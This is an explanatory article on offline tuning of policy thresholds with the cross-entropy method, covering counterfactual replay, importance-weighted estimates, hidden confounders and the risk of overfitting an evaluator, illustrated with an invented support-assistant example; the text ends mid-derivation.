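# Tuning policy parameters offline with the cross-entropy method, and the risk of overfitting the evaluator

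## The task and its parts

The cross-entropy method searches for solutions to problems where one can score a candidate but cannot work out the best one directly. It draws a batch of candidates at random, keeps the best-scoring few, and draws the next batch around them. It can be used to tune a policy, the rule a system uses to choose its actions. Many policies contain a few numbers that somebody has to pick, such as the stock level at which a shop reorders, or the confidence an automated assistant needs before it answers a customer without help.

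Offline tuning searches for good parameter values using only records of past cases. It requires a way to work out how those cases would have gone under other values. It is fast, and it is safe because the candidate values are never tried on customers. The danger is that the search can settle on values that score well on the records for reasons that have little to do with how well they would work in practice.

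The task has four parts: a policy with few tunable parameters, a store of past episodes, a judge and a search.

A *setting*, written θ, is one choice of values for all the policy's tunable parameters. A *logged episode* records a past case's inputs, the action the system took and the outcome. The *logging policy* is the policy that was running at the time. Because each episode shows only what followed from the action taken, tuning with logged episodes requires *replay*, which means working out from an episode what another setting would have done and what would have followed.

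The *judge* is an evaluator that turns each outcome into a score. It is fixed, meaning that it applies the same standard to every setting the search tries. It may be a formula, a learned model or a language model, and one project can need more than one kind. For instance, *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) marks multiple-choice answers by matching them against the correct option, and free-form answers by asking a language model whether they mean the same as the reference. The search only proposes settings, receives their scores and proposes more. The cross-entropy method is one of many ways to do this.

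A recent project shows the four parts together, though it uses a different search method. In *LLMs Improving LLMs*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted better rules for allocating computation while a language model works on a mathematics problem: when to start another line of reasoning, when to drop one, and when to stop. To avoid running the model again for every candidate rule, they stored 128 reasoning attempts for each pairing of model and problem and tested the rules on those. The evaluator was a formula that scored correctness against a known answer and subtracted a penalty for computation. A language-model coding agent searched for better rules by rewriting the rule over five rounds, which took 160 minutes and cost $39.9 in total.

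In early trials, the agent kept proposing rules with up to ten parameters, and the search produced extreme thresholds that saved computation on the search problems but were not sound in general. Zheng and colleagues therefore made every rule depend on a single number. This kind of overfitting is one reason to give a policy few parameters. On average across four models, the rule they found roughly matched the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 attempts (45.3% against 45.2%) while using about 69.5% fewer tokens, the units of text they used to measure computation.

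*Dream-COP* (2026), which searches for algorithms for problems such as route planning, has a similar loop. It scores each pair of a policy and its parameters by mean reward on replayed search runs, then uses the best pair in the next real run.

### True value and measured score

Two quantities need keeping apart. The *true value* of a setting, V(θ), is how well it would do in use by the standard that matters. Written as an average over the cases the system will meet,

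V(θ) = E[u(x, θ)],

where x is a future case, u(x, θ) is the real worth of what happens when the policy handles x under setting θ, and E is the expected value. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, define the value of a recommendation policy in the same way. Their reward is 1 if the user streams the recommended item and 0 if not, and the policy's value is the expected reward over the users who arrive, the items it picks and the users' responses. Nobody can read this number off exactly. A live trial gives an estimate, and a longer trial gives a better one.

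The *measured score*, S(θ), is the average that the judge gives a setting over the replayed episodes. With n episodes,

S(θ) = (1/n) × [J(o₁(θ)) + J(o₂(θ)) + … + J(oₙ(θ))],

where oᵢ(θ) is the outcome that replay yields for episode i under setting θ, and J is the judge's score for it. A computer can produce S(θ) in moments for any setting that replay can handle. The search maximises S. The people running it want a high V.

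### Why not tune on live cases?

Policy parameters are tuned offline mostly because live trials are slow. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking*, report that an offline evaluation at Airbnb takes one to two hours, while an A/B test, in which randomly chosen visitors get the new version, takes weeks. Guests generally travel only about twice a year, so traffic is thin. They may search for days before booking, so outcomes arrive late. In a mature system, each change also has a small effect, which takes longer to detect.

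These delays are tolerable when comparing two or three candidates, but a search needs far more. Ten rounds of 100 settings each, tested live one at a time for two weeks each, would take more than 38 years. Running the tests in parallel would split the same visitors among them and make each test slower.

Live trials also expose people to bad settings. Douglas and colleagues point to medicine, advertising and recommendation as areas where online experiments can be costly or unethical and can leave participants worse off. A search exposes people to more bad settings than an ordinary trial would, because most settings it proposes in the early rounds are poor. Long experiments also delay improvements that are ready to ship.

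Zhang and colleagues describe offline evaluation as efficient and free of risk but too inaccurate to pick the candidates for an A/B test. One cause of the inaccuracy is that the logs contain only the listings that the old ranking showed. Another is that the usual offline metric, which rewards a ranking for placing relevant items near the top, often does not track the share of visitors who book. In the notation above, S and V diverge in ordinary commercial practice, even before anyone searches hard for settings that raise S.

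### A running example

Consider a company with a support assistant. The example is invented, and so are all its numbers. For each incoming request the assistant produces a confidence c between 0 and 1. Two thresholds, a and b, with a no larger than b, decide what it does next:

- if c is below a, it passes the request to a person;
- if c is at least a but below b, it asks the customer a clarifying question;
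- if c is b or higher, it answers at once.

A setting is therefore a pair, θ = (a, b). The company has 400 past requests on file. It has replayed each of them under all three actions, and a language-model judge has scored the resulting 1,200 outcomes from 0 to 1. The scores sit in a table with 400 rows and three columns. Three of the rows might look like this:

| Request | Confidence c | Score if passed on | Score if asked | Score if answered |
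|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late delivery, refund wanted | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Unclear billing complaint | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Password reset | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

Under the setting (0.4, 0.7), the assistant passes on the refund, asks about the bill and answers the password request. The three entries are 0.80, 0.85 and 0.95, and their average is 0.87. Under (0.3, 0.5), it asks about the refund and answers the other two, and the average falls to 0.65. The measured score S(a, b) is the same average taken over all 400 rows, with one entry from each. The thresholds only determine which column counts in each row. They don't change c or the entries, so one table serves every pair (a, b) and the judge doesn't have to score anything again during the search.

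But the company cares about whether future customers get their problems solved and how much staff time that takes. V(a, b) represents this, and the table has no column for it.

Real systems use thresholds of this kind. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes content moderation in which a language model's verdict stands if its estimated chance of being right reaches a threshold, and otherwise goes to a human reviewer. Its cost formula weighs undetected mistakes against the reviewer's time. *LoMASA* (2026), an assistant for quoting prices to business customers, sends a decision from a quick first pass to a longer reasoning step when confidence is too low. It uses stored validation data to choose the smallest threshold at which at most 10% of accepted decisions are wrong.

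The right thresholds are hard to guess in advance. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three thresholds for asking a question, with five language models on two benchmarks, and none was best in every case. On the shopping benchmark, the average score for asking only when a question was needed barely changed between thresholds of 0.25 (0.464) and 0.5 (0.455), but fell to 0.291 at 0.75. *Value of Information* (2026) found that a well-tuned confidence threshold could perform about as well as the paper's more elaborate method, but that the best threshold varied with the task and the penalty for asking. The paper treats this as a reason to give up thresholds, but someone who prefers a simple policy could instead tune them on their own data.

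With only two thresholds, the company does not strictly need a clever search. S(a, b) changes only when a threshold crosses the confidence of one of the 400 requests, so at most 80,601 settings behave differently. A laptop can score them all, which makes the example easy to check. Scoring every setting does not scale to larger policies, since six interacting parameters with 20 candidate values each already give 64 million combinations.

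### Where the search comes from

The cross-entropy method began as a way to estimate very small probabilities. In 1997, Reuven Rubinstein of the Technion published an adaptive algorithm for estimating the probability of rare events in complex random networks. Plain simulation is inefficient for this because almost every run ends without the event. Rubinstein instead simulated under altered conditions that made the event common, used the simulation results to choose those conditions, and corrected the estimate for the alteration.

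*A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (De Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) illustrates the gain over plain simulation with a small network whose links have random lengths. The task is to estimate the probability that the shortest route across the network exceeds a given length, which is about 13 in a million. Plain simulation took 100 million samples and well over an hour and a half to estimate this with a relative error of 3%. The cross-entropy method reached the same precision in under four seconds.

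Rubinstein extended the method to optimisation in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Combinatorial and Continuous Optimization* (1999). When candidate solutions are drawn at random, an excellent score is a rare event, so a procedure that keeps shifting the sampling until that event becomes common will end up drawing excellent candidates. De Boer and colleagues reduce the method to two repeated phases: generate a random sample, then use the results to adjust the random mechanism so that the next sample is better. The method is still used, and *Follow the Winners* (2026) applies it to fine-tuning language-model agents.

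Mannor, Rubinstein and Gat (2003), in *The Cross Entropy Method for Fast Policy Search*, brought the method to policies with "a small number of parameters". Their approach makes no assumption about how smoothly performance changes with those parameters. Most rival methods need such an assumption because they follow a slope. The support assistant's measured score has no slope for them to follow, because it is flat almost everywhere and jumps wherever a threshold crosses a request's confidence.

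One test used a shop that tops up its stock to a fixed level, and the task was to find the level with the lowest average cost. With 100 candidate levels per round, the search settled close to the best level in 5 to 11 rounds, which took one to four seconds. With seven goods and seven levels to choose, it came within about 0.1% of the best threshold policy found by a much slower search.

Mannor and colleagues had two advantages that offline tuning lacks. They scored candidates with a simulator that could keep producing new demand, whereas the support company tests every setting on the same 400 requests. Their cost formula was also exactly what they wanted to minimise, so there was no separate judge that could be wrong. No published study seems to have tested cross-entropy search, replayed episodes and a fixed judge together from end to end.

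Without those advantages, the search can overfit in two ways. It can pick thresholds that happen to suit the 400 logged requests but not the next 400. It can also fit the judge's systematic errors, picking thresholds that lead to outcomes the judge overrates. More data of the same sort reduces only the first kind of overfitting.

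## Replaying past episodes to score untried settings

Only 400 of the 1,200 scores in the support company's table can come from its log, one for each request. The other 800 are for *counterfactual outcomes*, the outcomes of actions the assistant did not take. If those scores are wrong, the search will tune the thresholds to the errors.

An engineer can handle the missing scores in four main ways: re-run an episode from a saved state with a different action, keep only the episodes in which the new setting matches the log, reweight the logged outcomes, or simulate the missing outcomes with a model. Re-running and simulation fill in the table entry by entry. Matching and reweighting estimate the average, S(θ), from the 400 existing scores without filling in the missing ones.

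### Re-running an episode from a saved state

If a system saves its complete state just before each decision, an engineer can later restore that state, make the system take a different action, run the episode to its end and score the result. This needs no model of how the environment would have responded, because the environment runs again. Three projects from 2026 worked this way. None tuned thresholds, but they show roughly what re-running requires and what it can reveal.

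Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, trained a language-model agent to fix reported faults in software. The usual training signal arrives only at the end of a session of up to 50 steps, when hidden tests pass or fail, and every step gets the same credit. Li and colleagues chose up to four steps per session where the agent had been unsure what to do, preferring steps that changed files. At each one they restored the repository, drew a different action from the same model and let the model continue to a finished patch. The original action earned a credit of 1 if the original session passed the tests and the alternative failed, −1 if the reverse happened, and 0 if both ended alike. In one session the agent had opened a test file at its third step and gone on to correct a tolerance value. In the alternative branch it opened the documentation instead, never identified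 the right value and failed, so opening the test file earned a credit of 1.

The trained model solved 41.7% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, compared with 36.4% for ordinary training on the same number of sessions. Replay increased the GPU time for a training run from 188 to 321 hours. Ordinary training reached 36.7% when given the same hardware for the same time, so most of the gain remained. In smaller experiments with one training run each, the gain disappeared once replay took four times as much GPU time.

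Re-running every decision often takes too much compute, so Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, re-run only some. Their agent answers questions that need facts from several passages, such as where a museum's founder was born. It scores 1 if the answer and the full set of supporting passages are correct, and 0 otherwise. The system restores the agent's tools twice at a saved decision point. One branch takes the agent's own action, the other takes a substitute, and the same frozen copy of the agent finishes both. A predictor estimates the value of every decision, and re-runs of a random subset correct the estimates.

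The resulting agent scored 56.7% on the HotpotQA question set and 36.8% on the MuSiQue set, 4.2 and 3.9 points above an agent with the same access to re-runs but without the statistical correction. The benefit built up slowly. After a single training update on identical data, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

The third project comes closest to offline tuning, because it had an outcome judge and re-running exposed a mistake in that judge. Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson studied a simulated warehouse robot that sometimes gets stuck (*Teaching a Tree to Recover*, 2026). A supervisor decides whether the robot should plan a new route, wait, call a person or continue. A language model makes these decisions at first, and a decision tree turns its repeated answers into fixed rules. The outcome judge credits a recovery if the robot then advances a metre along its route within 25 control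 cycles (five seconds).

One early rule made the robot wait whenever a moving pedestrian blocked its path. The judge scored this rule well almost every time, because the pedestrian would walk on and the robot would then move. After each episode, the system also re-ran the recording with a recovery replaced by "continue". It labelled the recovery *needed* if the robot now failed or arrived more than ten steps later, *unnecessary* if little changed, and *harmful* if the robot arrived more than ten steps sooner or succeeded where it had failed. By the sixth episode, the system had labelled ten of the waits unnecessary or harmful and none needed, and it retired the rule. The same thing happened in all three runs.

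Versions without replay kept the rule and waited about 500 times per run, compared with 148 for a set of hand-written rules. They failed on layouts where the obstacle never moved or where waiting used up the time allowed. On average, the full method handled 198 of the 200 training layouts correctly, and a version with the judge but no replay handled 194. On 100 new layouts the averages were 94.7 and 92.7, but this is weaker evidence because one of the full method's three runs did no better than the runs without replay.

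The judge correctly observed that the robot moved after waiting, but it was wrong to credit the wait without a comparison to a robot that did not wait. A support company could make the same mistake by noticing that customers are usually satisfied after a clarifying question. Many of them might have been just as satisfied with an immediate answer, and the company would need a table with both scores to find out.

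### When the same episode runs differently

Re-running depends on reproducible randomness, meaning that a restored episode should repeat itself if nothing changes. An easy way to check this is to re-run some episodes with their original actions and compare the results with the log. Meng and colleagues compared the saved state and the next observation in almost 40,000 restorations and found no mismatches, which puts the true mismatch rate below about 0.015% on each set of questions with 95% confidence.

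In ordinary software, some tests depend on the order in which they run, on the time zone or on a website that has since changed. Li and colleagues ran each task's reference solution three times with different random seeds and test orders, and dropped the task if the verdicts differed. This removed 6.8% of one pool of tasks and 9.4% of another. They also froze the versions of all software packages and recorded the replies to web requests, so that every branch would receive the same files and replies.

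A replay can drift simply because the computer is busy. The warehouse robot's controller had half a second for each calculation, so a busy laptop might cut off a calculation that an idle one would finish, and the robot would then steer differently. Even on an idle laptop, 1–2% of replays drifted before they reached the decision in question, and Ceder and colleagues discarded the labels from those replays.

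Small random differences are tolerable. When Li and colleagues replaced the output of 5% or 10% of replayed steps with output recorded in other runs, the agent's success rate fell from 36.2% to 35.6% and 34.8%, respectively, again with one training run for each figure. Averaging several re-runs reduces this noise, but it does not remove a consistent difference between the replayed environment and the real one, such as a test server that always responds faster than the live service.

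The support company has a harder problem because it can't recreate how its customers would have responded. It can rerun the assistant on any old request and have the judge score the new answer. But if the assistant never asked a clarifying question in the original conversation, nobody knows what the customer would have replied, and if it never passed the request on, nobody knows what a member of staff would have done. Rerunning can therefore fill one column of the table but leaves large gaps in the other two.

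### Keeping the episodes that agree with the log

Matching can score a setting without saved states. It averages the scores of the logged episodes in which the policy, under that setting, would have chosen the logged action. Lihong Li and colleagues described this method in 2011 as a way to compare news recommenders without showing their recommendations to readers.

The average is fair if the logging policy picked its actions uniformly at random, because the kept episodes are then a random sample of all the episodes. But with three possible actions, only about a third of the episodes are kept, or 133 of the company's 400. Each further decision within an episode divides that number by three again. If handling a request took five decisions, on average fewer than two of the 400 logged requests would agree with the new setting on all five.

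Matching can mislead badly if the logging policy did not choose at random. Suppose it answered easy requests and passed on hard ones. For a setting that answers everything, matching would keep only the easy requests, so the measured score would not reflect how the setting handles hard ones.

### Reweighting the logged outcomes

A logging policy can choose actions at random but with unequal probabilities. Reweighting corrects for this if the log includes those probabilities.

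Let pᵢ be the probability with which the logging policy chose the action aᵢ that it took in episode i, and let π(aᵢ | xᵢ, θ) be the probability that the new setting would choose the same action in the same case xᵢ. The *importance weight* of the episode is

wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ, θ) / pᵢ.

With Jᵢ for the judge's score of the logged outcome, the *inverse-propensity estimate* of the measured score is

S_IPS(θ) = (1/n) × (w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ + … + wₙJₙ).

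Each logged score is weighted by π(a | x, θ) / p(a | x), where p(a | x) is the probability that the logging policy takes action a in case x, and π(a | x, θ) is the probability under the new setting θ. Dividing by p(a | x) makes an action that the logging policy took one time in four count four times, to stand in for the three occasions when it did something else. In the expected value for case x, each action's score is multiplied by both p(a | x) and its weight. The two p's cancel, leaving the expected score under the new setting.

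Suppose the assistant's usual thresholds were (0.4, 0.7), but for a trial period it took its usual action with probability 0.5 and each of the other two with probability 0.25. The company wants to score the new setting (0.4, 0.5) using four logged requests. A threshold policy is deterministic, so the new setting chooses each action with probability 1 or 0.

| Request | c | Logged action | p | New setting's action | Weight | Score |
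|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late delivery, refund wanted | 0.35 | pass on | 0.50 | pass on | 2 | 0.80 |
| Unclear billing complaint | 0.58 | ask | 0.50 | answer | 0 | 0.85 |
| Change of address | 0.62 | answer | 0.25 | answer | 4 | 0.60 |
| Password reset | 0.92 | answer | 0.50 | answer | 2 | 0.95 |

The weighted scores are 1.60, 0, 2.40 and 1.90. Their sum is 5.90, and dividing by four gives 1.475, which is impossible because the judge's scale stops at 1. The formula is correct on average over many logs, but the estimate from a single small log can be far from that average.

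The *self-normalised* estimate divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes:

S_SN(θ) = (w₁J₁ + … + wₙJₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ).

In the example this is 5.90 / 8, or about 0.74. The result always stays within the judge's scale and usually varies less, but it has a small bias that shrinks as the log grows. The same weights also give a rough measure of how much information is left, the *effective sample size*, (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²). Here it is 64 / 24, so the four episodes carry about as much information as 2.7 equally weighted ones.

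A *doubly robust* estimate adds a predictor. Let m(x, a) be a model's guess at the score for taking action a in case x, and let aθ be the action that the new setting would take. Then

S_DR(θ) = the average over episodes of m(xᵢ, aθ) + wᵢ × (Jᵢ − m(xᵢ, aᵢ)).

The estimate starts from the model's guess and corrects it wherever the log lets us measure its error. Suppose the model predicts 0.75 for passing on the refund, and 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90 for answering the other three requests in the order of the table. These average 0.7125. The weighted corrections are +0.10, 0, −0.40 and +0.10, which average −0.05 and bring the estimate down to 0.6625.

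The full table from earlier gives 0.40 for answering the billing complaint, so the true average for these four requests is (0.80 + 0.40 + 0.60 + 0.95) / 4, or 0.6875. In this small example the corrected figure is no closer to the true average than the raw guess, although both are much closer than 1.475. The doubly robust estimate's advantage appears over many episodes, because it is right on average if either the recorded probabilities or the predictions are right.

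Meng and colleagues apply a correction of the same form, except that their probabilities describe which decisions the system re-ran, not which actions a logging policy took. They tested it on 2,000 artificial decision points where they could calculate every possible future. The predictor alone had a typical error of 0.116, inverse weighting without a predictor had 0.069, and combinations of the two had 0.065 to 0.067. Averaging over 256 repetitions removed most of the random noise from these figures, so they mainly show how much systematic error the weighting removes.

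The predictor matters more when there is only one log to work with. In Meng and colleagues' setting, the variance of the corrected estimate for one decision is

σ²/q + (1/q − 1)(d − Δ)²,

where q is the probability of re-running the decision, σ² is the noise in the re-runs, Δ is the decision's true worth and d is the prediction. With q = 0.1, a prediction that is off by 0.3 adds 0.81 to the variance, and one that is off by 0.1 adds only 0.09. But no predictor can reduce the term σ²/q. A poor one is worse than none, since the combination beats plain inverse weighting only if the prediction lies closer to the truth than a guess of zero.

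Errors in the recorded probabilities bias the estimate, and a longer log does not remove the bias. Meng and colleagues show that if the true probability is q and the log records r, the estimate is off by (1 − q/r)(d − Δ), where d − Δ is the predictor's error. Recording 0.2 when the true probability was 0.1 leaves half of that error in place. Such mistakes are easy to make. A developer may round the probabilities before storing them, or a safety rule may override the chosen action after the software has logged its probability.

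Large weights are also a problem, even when the probabilities are accurate. Meng and colleagues did not let q fall below 0.05, so a single correction could have a weight of up to 20. In a typical batch, one per cent of the decisions still carried about 26% of the total weight. A search can select settings whose scores depend on a few heavily weighted episodes.

In episodes with several decisions, the weights multiply. In *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda*, Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) tried reweighting on a puzzle in which an agent makes 50 moves, each with five options. Their logging policy chose uniformly at random, so every sequence of moves was possible, but each had a probability of only one in 5⁵⁰, about one in 10³⁵. Reweighting produced relative errors above 0.8 for all three policies they evaluated.

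### Why fixed thresholds defeat reweighting

*Coverage* is the extent to which the logged episodes contain the actions that a new setting would take. The puzzle had coverage in principle but far too little data to benefit from it. A log from a policy with fixed thresholds has no coverage where it matters most, which is where a new setting would choose a different action.

With thresholds fixed at (0.4, 0.7), the assistant always asks a question instead of answering when its confidence is 0.6. To estimate what would happen if it lowered b to 0.5, the company needs outcomes for requests that the assistant answered with confidence between 0.5 and 0.7. The log contains none, so there is nothing to reweight, and another million requests handled with the same thresholds would not help.

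The formulas still return numbers, which is dangerous. The three requests in the original table averaged 0.87 under the logged setting (0.4, 0.7). Under (0.3, 0.7), the policy would ask about the refund instead of passing it on, so the refund gets a weight of 0. The other two requests get a weight of 1 and keep their scores of 0.85 and 0.95.

- The inverse-propensity estimate is (0 + 0.85 + 0.95) / 3 = 0.60. It treats the unknown outcome as a score of zero.
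- The self-normalised estimate is (0.85 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.90. It drops the refund altogether, as matching would.
- The true average, from the full table, is (0.60 + 0.85 + 0.95) / 3 = 0.80.

So the self-normalised estimate makes the new setting look better than the old one, although it is worse. A search using this estimate would favour settings that disagree with the log on the lowest-scoring requests, because disagreement removes those requests from the average. With the inverse-propensity estimate, the search would tend to keep the old setting, since every disagreement lowers the estimate. A doubly robust estimate would rely entirely on the predictor for the refund, with no logged outcome to correct it.

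The remedy is to randomise the logging policy before collecting the log, though the new setting can remain deterministic. The logging policy can take an unusual action now and then, as in the four-request example, or it can vary the threshold itself. Suppose the assistant draws a new b for each request, uniformly between 0.5 and 0.9. A request with confidence 0.6 then gets an answer with probability 0.25 and a question with probability 0.75. The company stores those probabilities and can later evaluate any b between 0.5 and 0.9.

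Varying the threshold affects only requests near the boundary, so it exposes fewer customers to odd decisions than random actions would. But the resulting logs can't be used to score b = 0.4, and data are sparse near the edges of the range. At confidence 0.51 the assistant answers only one time in forty, so that answer gets a weight of 40. Douglas and colleagues study how to choose a logging policy with later evaluation in mind.

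### Simulating what would have happened

A company that cannot restore its episodes and did not randomise its log has to model the missing outcomes. The simplest model is a predictor like m(x, a) above. A simulator plays out the whole episode. The support company's simulator might use a language model to play the customer.

An ordinary simulator generates its own cases and runs the policy on them, so the scores are wrong if those cases are unlike real ones. Buesing and colleagues proposed keeping the real cases and simulating only what the new action would change. They use a *structural causal model*, which splits an episode into fixed functions that determine what happens next and random quantities that the policy cannot influence. They call the random quantities the scenario. In the support example, the scenario would include what the customer wanted, how clearly they had put it and how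 patient they were.

Evaluating a new policy on a logged episode then takes three steps:

1. Infer the scenario from everything in the log, including what happened after the decision.
2. Replace the old policy with the new one.
3. Run the functions forward with the inferred scenario and score the result.

Replaying a past episode has the benefit of hindsight, unlike a simulation that starts from the request alone. Suppose the assistant answered a question about "my order" and the customer replied that she had meant another order. Unlike an invented customer's reply, hers shows that the request was ambiguous, so a clarifying question would probably have helped.

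The puzzle mentioned above was a version of Sokoban, in which the agent pushes three boxes onto targets in a ten-by-ten grid. At each step the agent saw each tile correctly with a probability of about 0.1, and otherwise the tile looked empty. Buesing and colleagues gave their model the true rules of movement and had it learn only what the starting layouts looked like. They then varied how much of a logged episode the model could use to infer the layout. When it used none of the episode, it generated many unsolvable puzzles, and its estimates of how well a policy would do were far off. The error fell as the model used more of the episode, and with all 50 steps the estimates were accurate for policies ranging from nearly perfect to nearly random.

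They also used the inferred layouts to improve a policy, and they call this method *counterfactually guided policy search*. It did better than the same search on invented layouts, and better than a version that inferred the layout from only the first observation.

This is good evidence that real cases work better than invented ones when the cases are hard to model. It helps the support company less, because the company already has 400 real requests on file. What it lacks is the rules by which customers respond, and the Sokoban experiment took the rules as given. The model also learned to infer layouts from examples labeled with the true layout, and a company would rarely have such labels for its customers' intentions.

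Buesing and colleagues consider accurate inference of the scenario to be probably their most restrictive assumption. If the model attributes a bad outcome to the agent's actions when the circumstances caused it, it will overestimate how much different actions would have helped. A search can then favor those actions, much as planners can exploit errors in a learned simulator.

### Hidden causes

Matching and reweighting also assume that the log contains everything that influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. Suppose staff quietly intercept most requests from angry customers and handle them themselves, but the log doesn't record anger. Of 100 customers, 50 are calm, and the assistant answers all of them with an average score of 0.9. The other 50 are angry. Staff intercept 40 of them, and the assistant answers the remaining 10 with an average score of 0.3.

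The log then contains 60 answered requests with an average score of (50 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.3) / 60 = 0.80, while a policy that answered everybody would score 0.60. Reweighting cannot correct this, because the log doesn't record that calm customers were more likely to get an answer than angry ones. A longer log would make the company more confident in the 0.80 estimate without bringing it closer to 0.60.

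Re-running from a saved state avoids the problem if the state includes the hidden cause. Meng and colleagues rely on this. Their snapshots preserve internal counters and other details that the agent never sees, and nobody has to identify which of them matter. A snapshot of the support company's software would not contain the customer's mood. A causal model could include it, but only if its builders thought of it and could infer it from the transcripts. Randomising the action is more dependable, provided that staff do not override the random choice.

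### Later steps that respond to the change

Changing one decision usually changes the decisions after it. If the assistant asks a question, the customer's reply shifts its confidence, and the assistant applies its thresholds again. The meaning of the score therefore depends on who or what produces the rest of the episode after the changed decision.

Ceder and colleagues removed one recovery, had the supervisor answer "continue" for the next 50 steps and then let hand-written rules take over. If the robot had ordered a second recovery within those 50 steps, the re-run removed that one too. Some recoveries may therefore look needed because the one that followed was also removed, so they treat the share of needed recoveries as an upper bound in such cases.

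Meng and colleagues let a frozen copy of the agent finish both branches, and they calculate how much using that copy can affect the scores. If two policies differ in at most 5% of their choices at each step and ten steps remain, their expected final scores can differ by up to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40, on a scale from 0 to 1. Small differences between policies can therefore add up, although this figure is a worst case.

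When testing new thresholds, the company has to apply them to all the later decisions in an episode too. If it finishes a branch with the old thresholds, the result shows the value of changing a single decision, not the value of using the new thresholds throughout. The three-column table is therefore exact only if every request involves one decision, or if a fixed procedure handles whatever follows a clarifying question. If the thresholds apply again after the customer's reply, the score for "asked" depends on θ, so one table can't be used for every setting. The company must then store a tree of branches or re-run the episode for each setting. With three actions and five decisions, a full tree has 243 endings per request.

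Some effects of a new setting occur outside the replayed episode. If the setting passes twice as many requests to staff, queues will grow, staff will have less time for each customer, and the scores for "passed on" will fall. Replaying requests one at a time cannot show this, because each replay is scored under the workload from the day the assistant handled the request.

### Choosing a method for the log at hand

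The choice depends mostly on how the log was collected, and fixing the logging policy in advance is much easier than compensating for it later.

| What the log contains | Method to use | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Complete saved states, in an environment that can run again | Re-run with the new setting to the end of the episode | Whether re-running the original action reproduces the log |
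| Actions chosen uniformly at random, few decisions per episode | Keep the matching episodes | How many episodes remain |
| Actions chosen at random with unequal, recorded probabilities | Reweight, self-normalised; doubly robust if a decent predictor exists | The effective sample size, and any override after the recorded choice |
| Fixed thresholds, no saved states | Simulate the changed cases, or randomise and collect a new log | The simulator's predictions against a few real trials of the missing actions |
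| Many decisions per episode | Re-run or simulate | Whether the new setting makes the later decisions |

Few real logs fit a single row. The support company could re-run its assistant to fill the "answered" column and use a simulated customer for the "asked" column. For the "passed on" column, it could use a predictor built from requests that staff had already handled. Entries from the log are more trustworthy than entries from the simulator, so the origin of each score is worth storing beside it. If the best setting leads mainly because of simulated entries, the company can try the untested route on a few dozen requests of that kind and see what real customers do.

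## Running the cross-entropy search

Once replay can score any setting, the company can start the search. The cross-entropy method draws settings from a probability distribution, which it adjusts after every round. For the support assistant's two thresholds, a and b, it can use a separate normal distribution for each, defined by a mean and a standard deviation.

### The steps

The user first picks a starting mean and standard deviation for each parameter, the number N of settings per round, the elite fraction ρ, and a smoothing weight α between 0 and 1. A round then goes as follows:

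1. Draw N settings from the current distribution.
2. Compute the measured score S(θ) of each one.
3. Keep the best-scoring ρN settings. These are the *elite set*, and the lowest score among them is the cutoff, γ.
4. Refit the distribution by taking the mean and standard deviation of each parameter over the elite set.
5. Smooth the result: the new mean is α times the elite mean plus (1 − α) times the old mean, and likewise for the standard deviation.
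6. Start the next round, unless a stopping rule applies.

Smoothing keeps part of the old distribution, so one unlucky round can't move the search too far. De Boer and colleagues got their best results with α between 0.4 and 0.9. They suggest stopping when the cutoff stays the same for about five rounds, or when the distribution narrows to a single candidate. With 400 logged requests, neighbouring confidence values are on average about 0.0025 apart. Once both standard deviations are well below that, nearly all draws make the same decisions, so more rounds are pointless. A company that doesn't fully trust its judge may want to stop much sooner.

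The search can return either the mean of the last distribution or the best-scoring setting it has drawn. The mean depends less on any one lucky score. But the search may never have scored the mean itself, so the company should score it before comparing it with other settings.

### One round with the support assistant

Suppose the company starts at (0.40, 0.70) with a standard deviation of 0.15 for each threshold. It draws ten settings, with ρ = 0.3 and α = 0.7:

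| a | b | Measured score | Elite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.781 | yes |
| 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.776 | yes |
| 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.772 | yes |
| 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.764 | no |
| 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.751 | no |
| 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.748 | no |
| 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.739 | no |
| 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.722 | no |
| 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.717 | no |
| 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.701 | no |

The elite mean is (0.25, 0.60). For each threshold, one elite lies 0.05 below the mean, one lies on it and one lies 0.05 above. The variance is therefore (0.0025 + 0 + 0.0025) / 3, or about 0.00167, and the standard deviation is about 0.041. Smoothing gives:

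- new mean of a = 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.295
- new mean of b = 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.63
- new standard deviation of each = 0.7 × 0.041 + 0.3 × 0.15 ≈ 0.074

The next ten draws will centre on (0.295, 0.63) and spread about half as widely as the first ten. A program that smooths the variances instead of the standard deviations would get 0.089 here, so it is worth checking which one a package smooths.

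In all three elites, b is exactly 0.35 above a, and this refit discards that pattern. Perhaps the width of the band in which the assistant asks questions matters more than its position. But the two normal curves are independent, so the next round will pair a low a with a high b as readily as with a low b, and the band's width will vary with a standard deviation of about 0.10. A distribution with a full covariance matrix, which also describes how the parameters vary together, would preserve the pattern, but fitting one to only three elites would be risky. Three points can easily line up by chance, and because these three lie exactly on a line, every later draw would lie on it too without smoothing.

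### Why the refit uses the elite mean and variance

Step 4 looks like common sense, but it also solves a precise problem, from which the method takes its name. Write q(θ; v) for the sampling distribution, where v stands for its adjustable numbers (here two means and two standard deviations), and v₀ for their current values. The ideal next distribution would be the current one restricted to settings that reach the cutoff:

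g(θ) = q(θ; v₀) × 1[S(θ) ≥ γ] / ℓ.

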